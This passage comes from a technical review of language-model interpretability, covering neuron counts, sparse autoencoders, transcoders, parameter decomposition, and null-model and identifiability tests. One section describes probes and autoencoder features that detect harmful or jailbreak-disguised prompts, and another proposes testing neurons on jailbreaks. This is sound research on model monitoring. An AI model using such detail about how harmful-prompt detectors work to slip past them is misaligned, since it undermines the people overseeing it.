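| Gemma 3 | 270 million and 27 billion parameters | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion and 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 billion and 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 billion and 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Even the largest Gemma 3 had to keep a much higher proportion of its neurons than the 7.8% in the original experiment. This is partly because the 7.8% excludes the neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's shared expert, which runs for every token alongside the experts that the router picks. Tigges and colleagues left all of the shared expert's neurons active, however weak their activations were.

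If the shared expert has 512 neurons in each layer, the same as the average for the chosen experts, then the model kept 320 + 512 = 832 neurons out of 4,608, or 18%, which matches the figure inneratom-ai report. When they ranked all the neurons together, so that weak ones in the shared expert could be switched off too, the model needed 12% to stay within the same limit. The 7.8% figure is correct for the chosen experts, but 12% is fairer for the whole model, and it still makes this model much sparser than the largest Gemma 3.

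The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that expert neurons were unusually selective about which tokens activated them most, but only among the tokens the router sent them. When they sorted the same tokens with a simple clustering algorithm instead, the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models comes from sorting the text beforehand. They have not run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself, so the effect there could be smaller.

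The post's data don't fully support its title, *LLMs are not already clean*. They show how many neurons a model uses but not whether a person can read them, and each neuron could be readable however many there are. A separate study of labels is planned. The number of neurons matters more for understanding the whole model. Reading one label per second, a person would need 79 hours to get through the 286,000 neurons that the largest Gemma 3 uses for a single token, and would then still have to work out how they combine.

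This is a small forum study, the group's first, and it had drawn no comments when it appeared in the record of the debate. Its counts also depend on ranking neurons by activation, a crude rule that ignores the length of their output vectors. Ranking them by actual effect might require fewer neurons. The number can be far smaller for a single task, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found neurons to be as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoders. A 2.9% limit also allows a smaller absolute rise in loss for a better model (0.087 for a loss of 3, but 0.058 for a loss of 2), which could explain some of the increase in the counts. Bushnaq's argument points the other way, since the same rise in loss may conceal more damage in a stronger model.

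### Text that the tests may have missed

Average loss, percentiles and automated descriptions all depend on the text that researchers run through the model. If one token in a million comes from an unusual kind of input, a corpus of 10 billion tokens contains 10,000 such tokens. Doubling the loss on those tokens would raise the average by about one part in a million. Neurons could therefore behave quite differently on such text without changing the 2.9% figure.

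testingthewaters made this the main objection to the work of Tigges and colleagues, given the field's aim of anticipating new problems. The post asks what was in the dataset and lists inputs worth trying: random words strung together; "glitch tokens", which make models behave erratically; the system prompts and written principles that companies emphasise in later training; and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Another suggestion is to invent a random process with hidden states, show the model a series of observations from it, and ask for the next one. The model could not have memorised the pattern, so its neurons would have to take part in working it out.

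The post also proposes judging the results by whether people can learn more about what the model will do from an explanation than from reading the prompt. For example, labeling a neuron as responding to Colorado adds very little when the prompt is about Colorado.

The text that the judge model wrote to activate neurons is a partial answer, because it activated them more strongly than anything in the corpus did. But it did so by giving each neuron more of what its description already mentioned. A jailbreak might activate the same neuron weakly, for a reason the description leaves out, and the 92.2% cut would remove that activation. Repeating the cut on jailbreaks and invented patterns would show whether weak activations matter more for those inputs.

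## Replacing neurons with learned units

Researchers who stop using neurons as their units of analysis have to find others. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* trained a second network to find such units in the activations of a small language model's only MLP layer. If the theory of superposition is right, there should be more of these units than neurons, with only a few active at a time.

### The sparse autoencoder step by step

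A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, takes a vector of activations x, turns it into a longer list of numbers that are mostly zero, and rebuilds x from that list. The encoder computes the list, and the decoder rebuilds the vector:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ)

x′ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Each learned unit i has an encoder direction eᵢ, which determines how strongly it fires, and a decoder direction dᵢ of length 1, which it adds to the reconstruction in proportion. The biases b and cᵢ are constants. Researchers call the whole set of units a dictionary. Training adjusts all of these numbers to reduce

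loss = |x − x′|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, and the researcher chooses its weight λ.

The pentagon of five features in two dimensions shows the effect of the penalty. When only feature 2 is active, the activation vector is (0.309, 0.951). A dictionary with one unit for each direction of the pentagon can rebuild this vector with a single activation of 1. Its encoder can use the same directions at 1.447 times the length, with a bias of −0.447. The active feature's unit then fires at 1.447 − 0.447 = 1, and its neighbours at 1.447 × 0.309 − 0.447 = 0. A dictionary whose units point along the two axes can also rebuild the vector, but its activations, 0.309 and 0.951, add up to 1.26. Both dictionaries have zero error, but the pentagon dictionary has a smaller penalty, so its total loss is lower.

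The penalty also makes units fire too weakly. For a lone feature of size 1, the loss is (1 − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the unit fires at 0.9 instead of 1. Many later SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest activations, a design called TopK.

The Anthropic researchers trained their SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 units. They chose a simple encoder because a more powerful search might recover features that the language model itself cannot access. They found no single satisfactory measure of whether a dictionary was right, and they took no position on whether models are really composed of features.

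Researchers name a unit much as they name a neuron. In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (March 2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind had a language model predict each unit's activations from its description, then scored the description by the rank correlation between the predicted and true activations. Averaging these scores over all units can mislead. If a dictionary had 99,000 units for particular pairs of words and 1,000 uninterpretable units that did all the reconstruction, 99% of its units would score well. Smith and colleagues therefore recommend weighting each unit by how often it fires.

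In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. They also found readable units in it, the best known of which responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. That year, OpenAI researchers trained a dictionary of 16 million units on one layer of GPT-4.

### What the dictionary leaves out

No SAE reconstructs its input exactly, so its readable units are of limited use if the part it misses matters. When the GPT-4 dictionary's reconstruction replaced the original activations at that one layer, the model predicted text about as well as GPT-4 had after 10% of its training, according to a figure cited in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026).

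A small reconstruction error would not show that an SAE had found the true features either. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activations from features they had chosen, and the SAEs recovered 9% of those features. Artificial data may be harder or easier for SAEs than a language model's activations, but it is the only setting in which anyone can count the features an SAE misses.

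### Splitting and absorption

The researcher also chooses the number of units, which changes what the units respond to. In a small dictionary, one unit may respond to punctuation in general. In a larger one, separate units may respond to question marks, full stops and commas, with no unit for punctuation in general, even if the language model uses that concept. Researchers call this splitting. According to a measurement cited in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), when researchers doubled the size of a dictionary, only a third of the units in the larger one represented new concepts.

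Absorption is harder to notice. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives the example of a unit for female names that fires for "Mary" and "Jane" but not for "Lily", because another unit has specialised in "Lily". The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose the model represents "female name" and "Lily" as perpendicular directions of length 1, and adds both when it reads "Lily".

| Dictionary | Units active on "Lily" | Sum of activations | Error |
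|---|---|---|---|
| One unit for each direction | 2 | 2.00 | 0 |
| The "Lily" unit points halfway between them | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |

Both dictionaries represent "Mary" in the same way, so training favours the one whose female-name unit doesn't activate on "Lily". Someone who used that unit to detect female names would miss every "Lily", and a list of the unit's strongest activations wouldn't show the omission.

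*A is for Absorption* (2024) measured absorption in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs, using units for the first letter of a word. It found more absorption in wider and sparser dictionaries. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, reports average absorption rates of up to about 0.35. Narrow dictionaries merge features instead, so there may be no dictionary size that avoids both problems.

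Better training might not help. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives conditions that the best dictionary must meet and finds that features are stable when switching one off leaves the possible values of the others unchanged. "Female name" and "Lily" fail this test, since no text mentions a Lily without mentioning a female name. Many concepts contain other concepts, so this is a serious restriction.

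Matryoshka SAEs try to fix absorption by nesting several dictionaries inside one another. The smallest has to rebuild the activations alone, which protects the general units. Smith and colleagues, who were otherwise pessimistic, thought this had made substantial progress. A more basic reply is that the language model itself might store "Lily" as a single direction. According to the survey, a dictionary can differ from the experimenter's list of features and still describe the model correctly.

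### Different units from different seeds

If an SAE finds the features a model really uses, two SAEs trained on the same model should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in the random seed for their starting weights. They matched the units of the two SAEs as closely as possible and counted a unit as shared if its encoder and decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of its match.

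Dictionaries from separate training runs on Pythia 160M, a small language model, shared 42% of their 32,768 units. For Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of 131,000 units, the figure was 30%. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the units in a typical dictionary appeared in none of the others. Larger dictionaries overlapped less. Older sparse autoencoders (SAEs), trained with a sparsity penalty, had more units in common across runs than TopK SAEs.

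Some of the unshared units were still readable. One fired for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.87 out of 1, and its nearest counterpart in the other dictionary responded to something else. So any single dictionary probably misses readable units that another run would find. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE is a useful way to divide up activation space but should not count as a complete list of the model's features.

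Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) offer a partial defence in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 units. On average, a unit from one run reappeared in another about 75% of the time, but most units recurred either nearly always or almost never. This doesn't contradict the 30%, because they compared only decoder directions and used a smaller model. Removing stable units damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable units tended to respond to fragments of words, capital letters and punctuation.

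They also found that the unstable units of different runs occupied much the same region of activation space. This suggests that the region is real and the individual units within it are partly arbitrary. If so, the method isn't just finding noise, but that doesn't help someone who wants to label one of those units.

### The harmful-intent test

Smith and colleagues tested whether SAEs were good enough to be useful despite their faults. The task was to detect prompts in which a user asks for something harmful, including prompts disguised by a jailbreak. They compared SAEs with a linear probe, one of the simplest detectors. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activation vector's entries, with weights fitted to labelled examples.

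The researchers took activations from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and trained on 4,046 prompts. They tested on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, which used jailbreaks absent from the training set. To make the task harder, they included prompts that only looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous instruction. They expected the linear probe to rely on accidental patterns in the training data. They expected a detector built from a few SAE units to respond to the relevant concepts and therefore do better on the new prompts.

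The linear probe instead generalized better than the SAE detectors. It ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one more than 99.9% of the time, even on the new kinds of prompt. No single SAE unit could fit even the training set. Detectors built from about 20 units fitted it and did well on similar prompts, but were distinctly worse on the new ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed about half the gap.

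Part of the reason was that the SAE had discarded information. When the researchers fitted a linear probe to the SAE's reconstruction, the probe's score fell by only 0.002 on familiar kinds of prompt. On the new kinds the score fell by 0.048, so the probe put about one pair in twenty in the wrong order.

Smith and colleagues cautioned that harmful intent may not be a basic concept in the model, in which case even a perfect dictionary would have no small set of units for it. They also used the SAE to clean the data. One of its best units for separating the two classes detected question marks, which worked because only the harmless prompts contained questions. Removing such accidents presumably helped the linear probe as well, which makes the comparison slightly unfair to SAEs. The best argument for keeping SAEs as an exploratory tool is still that a dictionary may contain things nobody expected,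 while a probe can only detect something that a person has already thought to label.

Even that advantage is smaller than it seems. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) also used SAEs to find accidental patterns and poor-quality data, but got similar results with simple methods without SAEs. Anthropic researchers did find a slight advantage for SAEs in detecting misuse related to biology, when they took each unit's highest activation anywhere in the prompt. But by 2025 several groups had looked for practical tasks on which SAEs clearly outperformed other methods, and had found few. DeepMind's team made research on SAEs a lower priority, and in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (December 2025) explained the team's turn towards methods it could check on practical tasks.

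### Transcoders

An SAE describes what a layer's activations contain, but not how the layer computed them. If one SAE is applied to an MLP layer's input and another to its output, their units are still connected through thousands of neurons, and the strength of each connection changes from prompt to prompt.

A transcoder replaces the layer. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, gave a wider network the same input x as the MLP layer and trained it to produce the same output, again with few units active:

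z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

loss = |MLP(x) − TC(x)|² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

The formulas are nearly those of an SAE, with the layer's output as the target in place of its input. The gain is in the connections. On a given token, a unit in an early transcoder contributes directly to a unit in a later one by

activation of the early unit × (its decoder vector · the later unit's encoder vector)

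If the bracket is 0.4 and the early unit fires at 3, it adds 1.2 to the later unit's input. On another text it might fire at 0.5 and add 0.2. The 0.4 is the same for every text, so a researcher can calculate it without running the model. Dunefsky and colleagues used a similar calculation to list the tokens that would most strongly activate one unit in GPT-2 small. The list included "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", so the unit apparently responds to surnames, chiefly Polish ones.

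They also rated 50 transcoder units and 50 SAE units from Pythia-410M without knowing which were which. They could interpret 41 of the transcoder units and 38 of the SAE units, not a meaningful difference. Later researchers built cross-layer transcoders, whose units can add to the output of several layers, and used them to draw attribution graphs of a model's computation.

A transcoder can match a layer's output and still compute it differently, just as a machine that carries digits can match every sum in a table without looking any of them up. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that a transcoder is wider than the layer it replaces and often uses a different nonlinear function, so it can carry out computations that the original layer could not. Transcoders also have the problems of dictionaries, since their units split as the transcoders get larger.

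### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition divides up the model's own weights to try to avoid using a substitute. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published the first version in January 2025. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) tested it on toy models. That June, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) introduced a method that could handle slightly larger ones. Several of the researchers then moved to Goodfire, and in spring 2026 Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a small but complete language model with a version they call VPD.

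The method writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces. Each piece has a vector v, which determines what it reads, and a vector u, which it writes:

output of one piece = (v · x) u

With v = (1, 0) and u = (0, 3), the input (2, 5) gives 2 × (0, 3) = (0, 6). There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can separate computations that overlap. Adding a leftover term makes the pieces sum exactly to the original matrix. A separate network estimates how important each piece is for each token, and training lowers these estimates so that as few pieces as possible count as necessary.

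VPD's crucial requirement is that removing any combination of the unnecessary pieces should leave the model's output intact. Suppose one piece adds 5 to a word's score and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so a test that only removed all the supposedly unnecessary pieces together would not detect their effects. Removing either one alone shifts the score by 5, which shows that both affect it. There are too many combinations to test them all, so VPD samples some at random and uses an optimiser to search for the most damaging ones.

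VPD's rule also prevents the use of a separate piece for every training text, each tailored to produce the right output for that text alone. Such pieces would reproduce the model perfectly but explain nothing. Under the rule, pieces made for other texts may stay partly switched on, and they would spoil the output.

The model has four layers and 67 million parameters, and VPD decomposed the 28 million outside the token vectors. This produced 9,972 working pieces, with an average of 205 needed on each token. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available pieces eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, whereas transcoders used nearly every extra unit. This is good evidence against splitting in VPD. The method also divided up attention layers, where SAEs and transcoders have worked poorly. One pair of pieces made several heads attend to recent tokens, and ablating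 the query-side piece sharply reduced that attention.

The decomposition is much less complete once one relies on the claim that most pieces are unnecessary:

| What runs | Loss | Share of training at which the original model had the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All the pieces, without the leftover term | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unnecessary pieces weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
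| Only pieces with some estimated importance | 2.94 | 12% |

The last figure is close to the 10% for GPT-4's dictionary, although VPD had replaced every layer and the SAE only one. The comparison is rough because the two models are so different. The search for damaging combinations found a larger gap. The divergence between the altered and the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps and 40.2 after 320. Guessing evenly among all 50,277 tokens would give at most 10.8. Removing the wrong combination of supposedly idle pieces can therefore wreck the output. Bushnaq and colleagues want more robustness, but they doubt that complete robustness is desirable, since an optimiser can combine tiny, irrelevant effects that would never line up in practice.

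In a forum post, *[Linkpost] Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the team called the approach "more-or-less ready" for models people care about. Results since then are mixed. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, reduced the computation needed by decomposing only what a model uses on chosen inputs. They extracted the part of the four-layer model that handles CSS, the language used to style web pages, with about 7% of the computation that the full decomposition took. They also removed memorised passages from a 12-layer model with negligible side effects.

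In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) report problems with VPD at larger scales. They decomposed one weight matrix in each of three models, then showed a language model four passages on which a piece was active, plus one intruder, and asked it to pick out the intruder. On Qwen-3-8B, it succeeded 22% of the time for VPD's pieces and 57% of the time for pieces from their own method. Guessing would give 20%. They ran VPD themselves, on one matrix at a time, so its inventors might get better results. They have also used their own method to decompose all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small, the largest model discussed here to be decomposed across all its layers.

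They reached 8 billion parameters by giving up much of what made parameter decomposition attractive. Their method learns a dictionary of activation features, each of which switches one piece of the weights on or off. They no longer require the pieces to add up to the original weights, or the network to keep working when unneeded pieces are removed in any combination, because these requirements had mixed or harmful effects in their tests. They describe a transcoder as a special case of their method, which is thus closer to a transcoder than to the method Bushnaq and colleagues defend.

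### What the choice of unit commits one to

An SAE unit is part of the SAE, not the language model, so it can have an accurate label and still correspond to nothing the model uses. Researchers who explain a model through these units therefore have to show both that the labels fit the units and that the units match the model. With neurons, they only have to check the labels and correct any that are wrong, because neurons are already part of the model. Parameter decomposition makes it easier to show that the units match the model, since its pieces can add up to the real weights. However, a separate network decides which pieces matter on each input, and that decision needs its own tests.

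Explaining a network in terms of its neurons also has drawbacks. Training doesn't push the network to give each concept a single neuron, so an explanation may need a great many of them. Retraining a language model from a new seed would also produce different neurons. But any particular model has only one set of neurons, while training ten dictionaries on it could produce ten sets of units.

An explanation built from learned units directly describes the model in which those units replace the neurons. It probably also applies to the original model if both make the same mistakes and respond the same way to interventions. Matching answers on ordinary text is weaker evidence, because the modified model can reach the same answers through a different computation.

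## Checking explanations against untrained networks and rival explanations

A method designed to find readable units may find them in any network, even an untrained one. To check for this, researchers use a null model, a comparison case that lacks the structure they claim to have found. The simplest null model for a trained network is the same architecture with random weights. Researchers run their whole method on both networks, and if the labels from the random network score as well as those from the trained one, the score is not evidence that training produced the structure.

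### Labels for networks that have learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this test on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They used five sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the residual streams of the ordinary models and of four altered versions. A language model described 100 units from each SAE. To score a description, they marked tokens in short passages and asked a language model to judge, from the description alone, whether the marked tokens were the ones that activate the unit. Guessing gives a score of 0.5.

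| Version of the model | What it contains | Label scores in the largest model | Tokens that activate a typical unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | The usual weights | High | More varied in later layers |
| Step 0 | The weights before training began | Close to trained | One or a few, in all layers |
| Re-randomised | Noise with the same mean and variance as each trained matrix | Close to trained | One or a few, in all layers |
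| Re-randomised except token vectors | The same noise, but trained vectors for the tokens | Close to trained | One or a few, in all layers |
| Noise control | Trained weights, but a new random vector each time a token appears | Near chance | Many |

In the smallest models, the random versions scored noticeably lower than the trained version, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. Several measures of how well the SAEs reconstructed the activations also did not reliably distinguish trained networks from random ones.

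The units in the untrained and re-randomised models differed from those in the trained model. In the model that had not begun training, one unit in layer 12 fired for the word "trainers". In a re-randomised model, a unit fired for "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The automated description said this unit fired for people or entities with authority over something, which sounds like a concept but is wrong. In the trained model, a unit in layer 8 responded to several words in passages about economic development.

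Heap and colleagues measured this difference using the entropy of each unit's activation across tokens. A unit that fires only for "trainers" has 0 bits of entropy, and one that divides its activation evenly among eight tokens has 3 bits. Entropy rose with depth in the trained models but not in the random ones. Only the trained models had units that fired on many different tokens and still had descriptions that scored well. One would expect such units if an SAE had found something learned, but an average over all units hides them.

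Two things could explain why a random network contains readable units. First, the text may already have sparse structure, which random layers preserve. If a token's vector is a sum of a few feature directions, x = Dz, multiplying it by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. This changes the directions but not z, the list of active features, which an SAE can still find. The noise control supports part of this account, since the readable units disappear when a token no longer has a consistent vector.

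The second reason is that random layers may add sparse structure of their own. In a toy experiment, Heap and colleagues fed a small random network either sparse artificial features or Gaussian noise. SAEs could represent the sparse inputs with much less activity than the noise. The difference was much smaller for the network's outputs, which suggests that the network makes almost any input look somewhat sparse. Heap and colleagues did not determine which reason matters more in transformers.

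A label for a unit in a random network can be accurate without showing that the network has learned a concept. The "trainers" unit, for example, does fire for "trainers". The same caution applies to neurons. Tigges and colleagues used random directions as their baseline. Repeating their labelling on an untrained copy of the model would also show how much of the readability comes from training.

Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model intact and randomised part of the SAE instead. They froze either the encoder or the decoder at its random starting values, or let each decoder direction move only a limited distance from its start. These baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary SAEs. On a test of targeted edits to the model, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72 for ordinary SAEs. The limited version is a lenient null model because its directions can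 turn by up to 37°, so a unit that starts at right angles to a real feature can still reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it. The 9% recovery of known features in their artificial data depends on the SAE design. TopK, the design Heap and colleagues used, recovered 43%.

### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose activity predicted the emotional content of the pictures. The analysis tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. At a 5% significance threshold, 10,000 independent tests on pure noise will produce about 500 false positives.

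*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results from research on neural networks. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a classification, can look just as plausible after someone randomises the network's weights. Probes can extract information from random networks with high accuracy. Searches for circuits and for whole algorithms have also produced explanations of random networks. These misleading results have various causes, and correcting for the number of tests removes only the easiest cases.

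The paper proposes a significance test that compares the trained network with B randomised ones:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

If 3 of 100 random networks match the trained one, the p-value is 4/101, or about 0.04. In one experiment, researchers trained linear probes to read the sentiment of film reviews from each layer of BERT, an older language model. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer, but at no layer were their results statistically distinguishable from those for 100 randomised copies of BERT. Presumably words such as "terrible" reveal the sentiment, and random layers pass enough of that information along. The probes used only 1,000 sentences, so a larger test might have detected a difference. BERT's advantage over the random copies did grow in later layers.

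The result was more favourable to the trained model in a second experiment, where probes on Pythia-160M predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The token vectors alone accounted for about 45% of the variance, and about 38% after passing through randomised layers. The trained model's final layers did clearly better than the random ones, so training had added some geographical structure. Comparing the probe only with guessing would have made it look as if the layers had added information that was already in the token vectors.

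More generally, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state which questions about the network the explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation they considered, and how they measure a wrong answer. The error of an explanation e is then

error(e) = average over questions q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

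where D measures how far apart two answers are. Researchers would report this error, how much the explanation changes with different seeds or data, and which alternatives they had tested. For SAEs, the overlap between dictionaries that Paulo and Belrose measured is a figure of this kind. The paper exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to suggest hypotheses, and notes that several null tests cost no more than one run of the network. That makes them a modest thing to ask of anyone publishing a percentage of interpretable units.

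### Several circuits that fit one network

An explanation can pass every null test and still have rivals that fit equally well. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if only one value of it fits the data, and we can ask whether an explanation is identifiable in the same sense. In a minimal example from *The Dead Salmons*, a network copies its input X (0 or 1) to two internal units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. One explanation is that A carries the signal, another is that B does, and a third is that either is enough.

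| | Input 0 | Input 1 | Input 0, A forced to 1 | Input 0, B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "Only A matters" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| "Only B matters" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| "Either is enough" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three explanations match the network on ordinary inputs. Choosing the smallest circuit would rule out the third explanation, the only correct one, and would not distinguish between the other two. Forcing each unit to 1 shows which explanation is correct. The researcher knows which units to force here, but in a large network the backup route may be unknown or may operate only in some contexts.

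Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the rival explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler operations in many ways, including "a or b, but not both" and "a without b, or b without a". When both inputs are 1, the two intermediate results are both 1 in the first method and both 0 in the second, although the final answer is 0 either way.

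The researchers first looked for circuits that still computed XOR after they removed the rest of the network. They found 85, with an average of 535.8 consistent readings of the neurons as logic gates per circuit, or about 45,500 explanations in all. They then started with two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where each would fit. Both fitted perfectly, in 159 ways altogether. Zhong and colleagues had shown that separate networks can learn different algorithms for the same sum, but here the rival algorithms fit a single network.

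As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and none of the networks had exactly one. Some of these circuits are trivial variants of others, because adding a harmless connection to a working circuit produces another circuit. Networks that had to compute several functions at once had fewer explanations, presumably because they had less spare capacity. Language models also have a great deal to compute, so they might have fewer explanations too. But Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. Nobody knows whether the problem shrinks in language models, because nobody can enumerate their circuits.

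### When the mapping does the work

In these small networks, researchers read the neurons directly. In larger ones, they often use a framework called causal abstraction to look for an algorithm's variables in combinations of neurons. The basic test is to run the network on one input, but set the combination thought to represent a variable to the value it takes on another input. If the network implements the algorithm, its answer should match the one the algorithm gives when the variable is changed in the same way.

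For example, the sentence "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" should continue with "Juana". A candidate algorithm has one internal variable that records whether the second clause begins with the first or the second name. Copying this variable's value from a sentence with the opposite order should change the answer to "Kristi". To make the same swap in the network, researchers train an alignment map, which converts a layer's activations into new coordinates where one part stands for the variable. They replace that part with the one from the other sentence and convert the result back into activations. The score is the percentage of swaps that produce the predicted answer.

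The result depends on how flexible the map is. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the map is unrestricted, any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs the task. The proof relies on fairly mild assumptions, mainly that different inputs produce different activations at every layer. The activations then identify the input, so a sufficiently flexible map can work like a lookup table and return whatever activations lead to the required answer. A good fit can therefore come from an algorithm contained in the map, even if the network doesn't use that algorithm.

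The researchers also trained flexible nonlinear maps on Pythia models with random weights. The maps scored 100% on the task with the names, although the models could not do the task at all. In a model with 410 million parameters, linear maps came close to a perfect score only late in training, roughly in line with the model's own ability. But Sutter and colleagues could not give a principled reason to trust linear maps over others, and there is growing evidence that networks represent some information nonlinearly. The dilemma in the paper's title is that restricting the maps may miss real structure, while allowing more flexible ones may create structure that isn't there.

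### Simpler mappings and harder tests

The strictest choice is to use no map and take the neurons as they are. This avoids the lookup-table problem, but in a small network trained to compare pairs of vectors, it generally gave the worst fit of the options Sutter and colleagues tried. It doesn't guarantee a unique explanation either, since all 85 XOR circuits consisted of ordinary neurons.

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) showed that linear maps have problems too, because a linear map can join a direction that the model ignores to one that controls its output. Suppose a layer holds two numbers. The first, g, is −1 for a sentence about a man and +1 for one about a woman, and nothing later in the model uses it. The second, n, determines the verb, so the model writes "are" if n is positive and "is" if it is negative. For "The man next to the counter", g and n are both −1.

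We can also describe the same layer by u = g and v = n − 2g. This linear change of coordinates loses no information, and it gives u = −1 and v = 1. If we copy u = +1 from a sentence about a woman, leave v alone, and convert back, the new value of n is v + 2u = 3, so the model writes "The man next to the counter are". The experiment seems to show that the model uses gender to choose between singular and plural verbs, but n changed only because we chose coordinates in which changing u with v fixed also changes n.

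The researchers produced this effect in Pythia-1B with a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. They also found a case that could mislead a researcher acting in good faith. Llama-3.1-8B can add two-digit numbers, and a plausible hypothesis is that it stores whether to carry a one. If so, replacing that value in 27 + 64 with the one from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Using their map, the researchers found two dimensions in layer 20 that allowed such changes. When they deleted those dimensions, accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model hardly needed them to add. Other parts of the model may have compensated, but deleting a variable that the calculation relied on should have lowered accuracy more.

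Interventions are therefore necessary, but no single type is enough. The swap test shows whether a direction can control the answer, and ablation shows whether the model relies on it. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that agreement between a network and an algorithm under corresponding interventions does not necessarily show where the algorithm's variables are in the network. Testing on new material also helps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues' nonlinear maps scored low on names absent from the maps' training data, as one would expect if the maps had memorised the examples.

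### Whether several explanations are a fault

Philosophers discussed a version of this problem long before anyone applied it to language models. If a physical system computes something whenever its states can be matched to the states of a program, almost anything may count as a computer. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes how these "triviality arguments" led many philosophers to look for stricter conditions. The paper uses causal abstraction to state such conditions, and argues that the question of which mappings to permit is best studied together with generalization and prediction.

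They also describe a circuit with four binary inputs in two ways that differ without conflicting. In the first description, the circuit checks whether the left pair match, checks whether the right pair match, and outputs 1 if the two results agree. In the second, it checks the left pair, computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and copies that answer to the output. Each description contains all the information in the other. For example, if the left pair match and the final answer is 0, the right pair must differ.

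The descriptions seem to disagree about what happens if someone changes the result for the left pair. The output changes in the first description but stays the same in the second, because the interventions are different. The first keeps the right-hand result fixed, while the second keeps the final answer fixed, which amounts to changing both results in the first description. Both descriptions predict correctly once the researcher specifies what stays fixed.

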